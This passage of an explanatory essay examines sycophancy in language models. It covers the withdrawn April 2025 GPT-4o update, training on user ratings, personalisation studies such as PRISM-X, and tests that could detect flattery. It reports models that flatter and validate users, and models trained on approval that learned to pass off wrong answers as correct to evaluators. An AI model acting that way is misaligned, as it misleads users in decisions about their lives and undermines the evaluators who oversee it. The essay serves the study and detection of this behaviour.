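Cheng and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. The two conclusions are compatible if ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as people like. Developers would then lose users' approval by making a chatbot more critical, but gain none by making it more flattering. A reward model trained on these users' ratings would still learn to penalize disagreement, even when the user is wrong.

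### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

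Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users. In such trials it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and no automated test measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

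The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used in training. If users give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings will make the model more agreeable, and a trial that counts the same ratings will show an improvement. The trial therefore had little chance of detecting this mistake. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

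OpenAI published no figures from the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users liked the update or how many disliked it. Its early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem, including the use of thumbs data, which weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode is good evidence that a large company's user data can miss a serious fault, but weak evidence of how much training on ratings contributed to that fault.

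### Learning one person's preferences

A personalised system avoids the pooling problem by trying to learn what each user wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) tested a language model that did this by questioning people. Their answers often predicted their later choices better than written instructions or labelled examples did, and people reported that answering questions took less effort.

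*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a set of scoring functions shared by everyone, then estimates how much weight each person puts on each function, similar to the weights in a robot's reward. Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the last 15 pairs, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

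That is a good result from 15 choices, but it can't show that the adaptation was personal, because the comparison didn't include answers adapted to a different volunteer.

Instructions can also reveal what a study is testing. *FSPO* (2025), another test of personalisation with real users, tells participants at the start of its instructions that the study is about personalisation. This could encourage them to choose whichever answer looks tailored to them.

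The largest test is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 of the people who had rated answers for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which. The first had been trained on everyone's ratings and had also learned a separate adjustment for each person. The second had been trained on everyone's ratings without the adjustment, the third was given a written description of the person, and the fourth was an ordinary model.

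| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's ratings plus personal adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personalised model beat the ordinary one by 5.8 points, but only about 1.5 of those points came from the personal adjustment. The rest of the advantage was present without it. A study that compared only these two models would have attributed all 5.8 points to personalisation. The model that received a description did badly largely because its answers were shorter.

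Limited data may partly explain the small personal effect. Chen found that people in PRISM differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but half of them had about six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their individual weights well. People's judgements were also noisy. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants' highest-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time, even though they gave both judgements in the same session.

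Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by another language model. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher. If that relationship is causal, flattery raised the trained models' ratings by roughly one point. More specific answers would account for about twice as much, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from flattery. But the study measured what people liked and did not check whether the answers were correct.

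Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as the real ones. But they picked the real participant's favourite only 40% of the time when they read that person's conversations, and 32% when they held their own, compared with 25% for guessing. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for choosing between models for a whole population, but they are a poor substitute for people in a test of personalisation.

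### Checks that could catch shared errors

Expert verification has the best evidence. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the work was correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This works only when someone can establish the right answer, which is easier for a computer program than for marriage advice.

Developers who can't verify all their training data can still have experts check a sample of the trained model's answers. The sample should focus on answers that ordinary annotators approved, because misleading answers will be concentrated there. If experts check 200 approved answers and find 40 wrong, the true error rate among approved answers is probably between about 14% and 26%. Doing this before and after training would show whether higher approval came with more hidden mistakes.

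It is unclear whether giving annotators more time would help, because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit for their evaluators. Their task-specific reward model was trained on data from people who had no time limit, yet the language model trained on it still became much better at passing off wrong answers as correct. Extra time for the people who provide training data was evidently not enough to prevent this. More time for the people who test the finished model might help more, since three minutes was too short to read the passage. This would be easy to test by randomly giving some evaluators 20 minutes.

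Delayed ratings might help if people could first see how the advice turned out. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. They continued to rate the sycophantic one more helpful than the neutral one throughout, although by the end its users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). But participants rated each conversation as soon as it ended, so the study can't show how they would have rated it a month after following the advice.

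Telling people that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect them from flattery. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but flattery changed their opinion of their own behaviour just as much.

Some checks can be run immediately and without an expert. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. The most sycophantic version told both parties that they were not at fault in 63% of the disputes, compared with 25% for the ordinary version and 19% for the accurate one. Nobody is at fault only occasionally, so a model that clears both sides most of the time is clearly responding to who is asking. They also asked for feedback on the same piece of work with and without the words "I really like". Excluding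 ties, the ordinary version was more positive with those words in 95% of comparisons, and even the accurate version was in 65%.

Researchers could run the same test on a reward model by giving it identical advice for each side of a dispute and checking whether its score depends on whom the advice favours. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. It has not published a comparison showing how many bad updates these changes catch.
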